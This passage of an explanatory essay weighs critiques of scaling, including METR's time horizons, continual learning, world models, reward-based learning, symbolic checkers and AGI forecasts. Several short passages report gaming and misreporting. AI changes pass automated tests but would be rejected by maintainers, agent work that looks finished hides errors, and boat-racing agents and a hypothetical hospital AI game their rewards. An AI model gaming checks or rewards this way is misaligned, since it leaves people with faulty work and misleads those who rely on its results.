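Most objections to the time horizon concern the tasks used to measure it. These tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin also estimates that solutions to about a third of the tasks in the largest set were public, so models may have seen them in training.

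Witkin's other main criticism concerns how METR measured human times. By his estimate, METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly from people in its own professional network. It also paid them by the hour, which could have encouraged them to work slowly, although they earned bonuses for finishing quickly. Overestimating the human times would also inflate the models' time horizons.

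METR accepts much of this. It says the times it recorded for humans probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because its testers lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for an expert. A model can also pass the automatic tests without fully doing the job. In a study that METR's *Notes* summarise, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the SWE-bench tests.

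Marcus argues that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and he would like to see results at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that one faulty task could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Even if METR is right about the trend, the 99% horizon could be very short.

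Data from inside AI companies now allow a comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large improvements in seven months, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models.

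These results also don't fit a constant error rate. Agents completed 46% of tasks of one length and 35% of tasks twice as long. If the error rate were constant, they would have completed 21% of the longer tasks.

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), estimates from such data that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Naam then uses the models' ECI scores to predict their horizons on METR's benchmark, taking about five points as one doubling. The predicted horizons are 33 times the real-work estimate for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

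Part of this gap comes from measuring tasks by different people's working times. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed. Adjusting for that would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Another part comes from extrapolation, since the predicted horizons are longer than any METR had measured at 80%. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Researchers may also keep the easy tasks for themselves or hand over only the dull ones, which could push the internal figures in either direction.

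Naam's main point still holds after these adjustments, because other evidence supports it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Longer tasks and more attempts

When a model's coherence is weak, the effect of making it larger depends on whether anyone can check its answers. If a program can recognise a correct answer, inconsistency does little harm, because developers can run many attempts and keep one that passes, as they did with mathematical proofs.

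Without a checker, a developer can average several answers. Hägele and colleagues found that this reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. For the model that answers A nine times out of ten, averaging nine answers would reduce variance from 0.18 to 0.02, the same as its bias². Averaging more answers therefore reduces the erratic errors but leaves the errors that all the answers share, including any that come from a wrong training target.

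Neither method works well for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, an agent has about a 1% chance of making at least one in 100 actions, and a 63% chance in 10,000 actions. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes per action and still cause more accidents, because people trust it with many more actions.

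People also give better models longer tasks. If they always choose tasks at the 50% horizon, half the attempts will fail however good the model becomes. Each failed task would have taken a person about four minutes with GPT-4's horizon, but about 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview's, and the failure may be hard to see. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct.

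## Proposed structural additions

Critics of scaling argue that current models lack several abilities by design, and propose adding learning after release, models of the physical world, learning without human data, or symbolic components. The first proposal addresses the fact that an agent's parameters stay the same however many tasks it completes. An engineer who spends a day tracking down an agent's mistake will probably remember the cause, but the agent can use that lesson only if someone puts it in its next prompt. Defenders of scaling expect larger models to make these additions unnecessary. The critics' own systems often need a lot of data and compute too.

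### Learning after release

Hassabis said in February 2026 that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). Developers can train a released model further, but new training often destroys old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two parameters is enough to show why. Suppose it calculates

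y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both parameters start at 1. For inputs of 1 and 1 it correctly answers 2. A developer then trains it on a new problem, with inputs of 1 and 0 and a correct answer of 3. Changing w₂ has no effect here because the second input is 0, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ alone. The network now answers 4 to the old problem. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would solve both problems, but the new example gives the algorithm no reason to change w₂. Training on old and new examples together would give it one. Repeating the old training after every conversation would be far too expensive, though.

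Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly. Some recent designs separate new knowledge from old in a similar way. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and had each token use only a few of them. To teach the model a new fact, they changed only the slots that the fact used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the parameters. However, the test involved learning facts, which is easier than learning a job.

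Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm. The algorithm regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units to random values, because networks can otherwise gradually lose the ability to learn. In earlier experiments by Sutton's group, a network that learned one image-sorting task after another was right 89% of the time on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th. These experiments tested how well networks learn new tasks, not how well they remember old ones, so they only indirectly support Sutton's claim about forgetting.

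### Learning from fewer examples

People also need much less data than large models. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. On those figures, the models use 50,000 to about a million times as many tokens.

Part of this gap comes from an unfair comparison, since a child also sees, touches and hears things, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf receive far less sensory data and are just as intelligent. He also argues that the genome is too small to store a trained model. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while a leading model takes terabytes.

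Earlier learning explains much of why people pick up new skills quickly. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise things such as ladders and monsters. Players then took over 20 minutes to finish the game, instead of less than two. Someone who learns to drive in a few dozen hours likewise draws on years of experience with moving objects. But Patel points out that models need huge numbers of examples even for skills they learn after pretraining, when they have plenty of earlier learning to draw on.

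Defenders of scaling can reply that larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, so perhaps another twentyfold increase would close the gap. The Chinchilla formula gives a way to check. When a developer divides compute in the best way between size and data, the two penalties satisfy

A/N^α = (β/α) × B/D^β

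An infinitely large model would have no size penalty. Its data penalty could therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the total loss got any worse, and the amount of data could shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with the published constants and 7 with Epoch's. Patel rounds it to 10. A twentyfold increase in parameters would reduce the data needed only about fourfold, so on this evidence, size alone can't explain why people learn from so little data.

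The formula is extrapolated from models with at most 16 billion parameters, trained in the usual way. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern suggests that people's efficiency comes from very large networks that learn by a different process. If so, closing the gap would take both scale and a structural change.

Existing methods can also get more from the same text by using more compute. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to ones in its training set, then added its output to the data. This achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from using 20 times as much original text.

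### How far a long prompt can replace learning

The usual reply to both problems is that models already learn within a prompt. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly as soon as the prompt includes its documentation, with no change to the model's parameters. Keeping GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning in the prompt raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to nearly 100%. If a prompt could hold everything an agent had done, the agent might not need a separate way to learn.

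At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, however, a working year of 2,000 hours comes to 4 million words, or more than 5 million tokens. In an ordinary transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the record roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Hassabis told Big Technology in January 2026 that a more efficient context window would store only the important things, as the brain does. Deciding what is important is a large part of the problem. The judgement an experienced employee has built up over years is also harder to write down than a customer's preferences.

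Anthropic's researchers have been more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning seemed easier than it looked, and its researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November 2026, though, Patel still argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

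Patel also explains why inefficient learning may not matter much commercially. A person who had to read every public program before writing one would be unemployable, but a model can do that reading once and use what it learned in billions of sessions. Scaling can therefore cover common tasks without making models learn efficiently. It helps less with knowledge that exists only inside one company, or with problems that have never come up before.

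### Predicting the world instead of the words

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that making language models larger would not be enough to produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks a capable agent needs a world model, a part that predicts how its surroundings will change and what its actions will do. The agent could then try out plans internally before acting.

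A system could learn this by predicting every pixel of the next video frame. But even a small colour image, 256 pixels square, contains almost 200,000 numbers, and many of them depend on details that nobody can predict or needs to know, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the next image instead:

error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

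- x is what the camera shows now, and y is what it shows later.
- a is the action taken in between, if there is one.
- E is the encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector.
- P is the predictor, a network that estimates the later vector.

Both networks learn by reducing this error, so the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. But the encoder could also reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same vector. Meta's video version makes this less likely by calculating the target, E(y), with a copy of the encoder that changes slowly and isn't trained directly on the error.

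Meta used the second version, V-JEPA 2, to control robot arms. The system plans in four steps:

1. It encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. It predicts the results of many short sequences of movements.
3. It chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. It makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the process.

Meta reported that the robot picked up and placed objects it had never seen 65% to 80% of the time, in laboratories that were not in its training data. The researchers gave it pictures of the intermediate steps, so it did not work out the whole plan itself.

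LeCun's proposal changes what a system predicts, but so far it has needed scale as much as language models have. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of internet video before it was trained on only about 62 hours of robot recordings. By comparison, a ten-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours. Transformer reports that Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general world models to GPT-2. Suitable video is much scarcer than text, so companies are paying people to film themselves doing chores.

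Other world models do generate images. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic environment that an agent can move through. The environment lasts only a few minutes, and the agent can do little more than walk and jump. The company World Labs says such models, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, a generated city can look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone drives through it.

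These faults fit LeCun's view that predicting appearances is the wrong objective, but they could also be the faults of an early model that needs more data. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, supports the second reading. Its world model learned from about 2,500 hours of Minecraft recordings and can generate video of the game. An agent then trained only inside this model, never in the real game, and learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. It succeeded in only a small share of attempts, but no earlier agent had learned to do this from recordings alone.

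Defenders of scaling also reply that a separate world model may be unnecessary, since next-token predictors can form one themselves, as Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi model did. AAAI (2025), an expert panel report published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, contains the counterargument that an agent that only watches or reads learns which things occur together, while one that acts can test what causes what. This argument is weaker against current models than it was against GPT-3, because current models run programs, see the results and learn from them in training. They still have far less practice with physical objects, where each trial takes longer and mistakes can break something.

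### Learning without human data

David Silver shares Sutton's objection that language models depend on a limited stock of human knowledge. Both want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, a source of data that never runs out. Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company called Ineffable Intelligence that pursues this idea.

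One of the basic methods is temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. An agent keeps an estimate, V, of how well things will turn out from each situation. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

new V(s) = V(s) + η × (r + V(s′) − V(s))

Here s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, r is any reward received between them, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a game-playing agent estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and a few moves later at 80%. With η = 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 53%, so it learns before the game is over and without a teacher.

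The best precedent is AlphaZero, which Silver's team built in 2017. It applied the same principle with a different update. It was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. At each move, a search program used the network's estimates to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search preferred and the result of the game. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, without training on any human games. The same algorithm also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese form of chess.

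AlphaZero needed no human examples, but it needed enormous scale, playing about 44 million games of chess against itself during training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. It also had a perfect simulator, since the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does. Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that the real world is too complicated for any agent or simulator to capture, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. He calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for this reason. But an agent that learns only in the real world can't practice as many times as AlphaZero did. Sutton's proposal still includes large networks, since Oak Lab's target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts.

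Every game of chess also provides a reward, because even two players who move at random will eventually reach a win, a loss or a draw. A complete beginner therefore has something to learn from. In writing, a model that chooses at random from 50,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10⁹⁴ chance of producing one particular 20-token answer. Language models can learn from rewards because pretraining on human text has already made good answers reasonably likely. This is the argument for pretraining on human text before training with rewards, and so far no system has reached comparable general ability without that text.

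In open-ended work, the difficulty is deciding what to reward. An AI that manages a hospital could be rewarded for short waiting times, but it could shorten them by turning difficult patients away. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, agents ignored the race and circled endlessly to collect points. Silver and Sutton suggested in 2025 that a system could combine many measurements from the world and adjust their weights according to feedback from its users. The system would then depend less on any one measurement, though users could still approve of results that only look good.

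Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that such agents could also be harder to make safe. A model trained on human writing picks up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then refine. An agent that learns only from reward lacks that starting point. Removing human data may therefore allow a system to discover more, but it may also remove some of what currently keeps its behaviour acceptable.

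### Adding symbols and checkers

Marcus and other supporters of neurosymbolic AI want to combine neural networks with explicit concepts and rules. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a dense net whose holes shrink with more data and parameters but never disappear. He thinks people invent things by revising a graph of connected concepts, whereas a released model can only recombine what it has stored. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a symbolic procedure intended to revise concepts in this way.

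Its published results don't yet support the argument well. In one test, the system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet with overlapping scales, like a butterfly's wing. When two journalists from Transformer gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing work on structures inspired by butterfly wings for decades, so neither design was necessarily new.

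Systems that join a language model to a program for formal reasoning have better results. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) solves geometry problems by dividing the work. A symbolic engine derives everything that follows from the known facts. If that isn't enough, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the researchers compared several versions:

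| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points and lines | 18 |
| Engine with the trained language model | 25 |

Both parts mattered, and the learned part did better than human-written rules for the same job. The language model had trained on about 100 million program-generated proofs, so this hybrid also relied on scale.

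In 2024 a pair of DeepMind systems, one of which used the proof checker Lean, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, working in ordinary language without a proof checker. This result supports the case for scaling, because better models had made the symbolic part unnecessary for problems of that length.

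Checkers became important again in 2026 because some of the new proofs were far too long for people to check, unlike contest solutions of a page or two. A larger model can make fewer mistakes per line, but only a checker can guarantee that there are none. This is a good reason to keep a symbolic component, but it supports a narrower claim than Marcus's or Cao's, because the checker only guarantees the reasoning and the ideas still come from the language model.

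Many researchers expect symbolic methods to play a larger role than that. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is hard to say what counts as half. In AlphaGeometry, for example, the symbolic engine writes most of the steps in a proof, but it can't solve the harder problems without the language model's suggestions.

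### Forecasts that depend on the missing ideas

In the same survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would yield general intelligence. Participants could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body), so the 76% may be based on far fewer than the 475 participants. Two-thirds of the participants were mainly academics. The weaknesses listed in the panel's report include long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The proposals above are meant to address most of these weaknesses.

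Hassabis gives a similar list but expects general intelligence soon. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he named continual learning, long-term reasoning, consistency and some aspects of memory as unsolved. He thought existing methods would be part of the final system and could not imagine them proving a dead end. He gave even odds that the system will also need one or two big new ideas.

His forecast has since shortened. In February 2026 he expected general intelligence in five to eight years, according to Observer. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* gives his estimate from earlier in the year as three to five years, and his October estimate as two to three. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that by then he was Alphabet's chief scientist and no longer ran DeepMind day to day. That leaves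 little time for a missing idea to go from a first experiment to a finished system, so he must think either that existing methods will probably be enough or that researchers will find and scale up whatever is missing very quickly.

Patel's forecast rests on the second possibility. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He still thinks current models lack the same things, but he now expects them to automate AI research, and the automated researchers to make progress much faster than people could.

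Patel's main evidence is mathematics, where models have solved famous problems by persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or open up new areas. Patel answers that AI research depends less on these abilities, because developers mostly want to know which method gives better results, and they can test that without a deep theory. He also suggests that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because researchers already knew before 2017 that attention was useful. If the next structural change is also a new combination of known parts, a persistent model might find it.

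Marblestone accepts that a scaled-up model might invent a solution to continual learning even if scaling doesn't provide one directly. He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will have trouble moving beyond the current approach.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on Epoch's re-fit of the Chinchilla formula, doubts the speed for a different reason. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would set off an extreme acceleration in its own development within three years. That would require AI researchers to keep finding large improvements with a roughly fixed supply of compute and real-world data, and Erdil thinks the evidence that they could is too weak. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

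His opponent in the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50%. He expects limits such as data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI research is automated. His bet is nearly the same as Patel's and depends heavily on how much compute it takes to discover a better way of learning. Many earlier methods were developed with modest resources, which favours Patel and Kokotajlo. But if each promising idea has to be tested in a large training run, a shortage of chips would slow down even a million automated researchers.

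Erdil is more cautious about the acceleration than about ordinary progress. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
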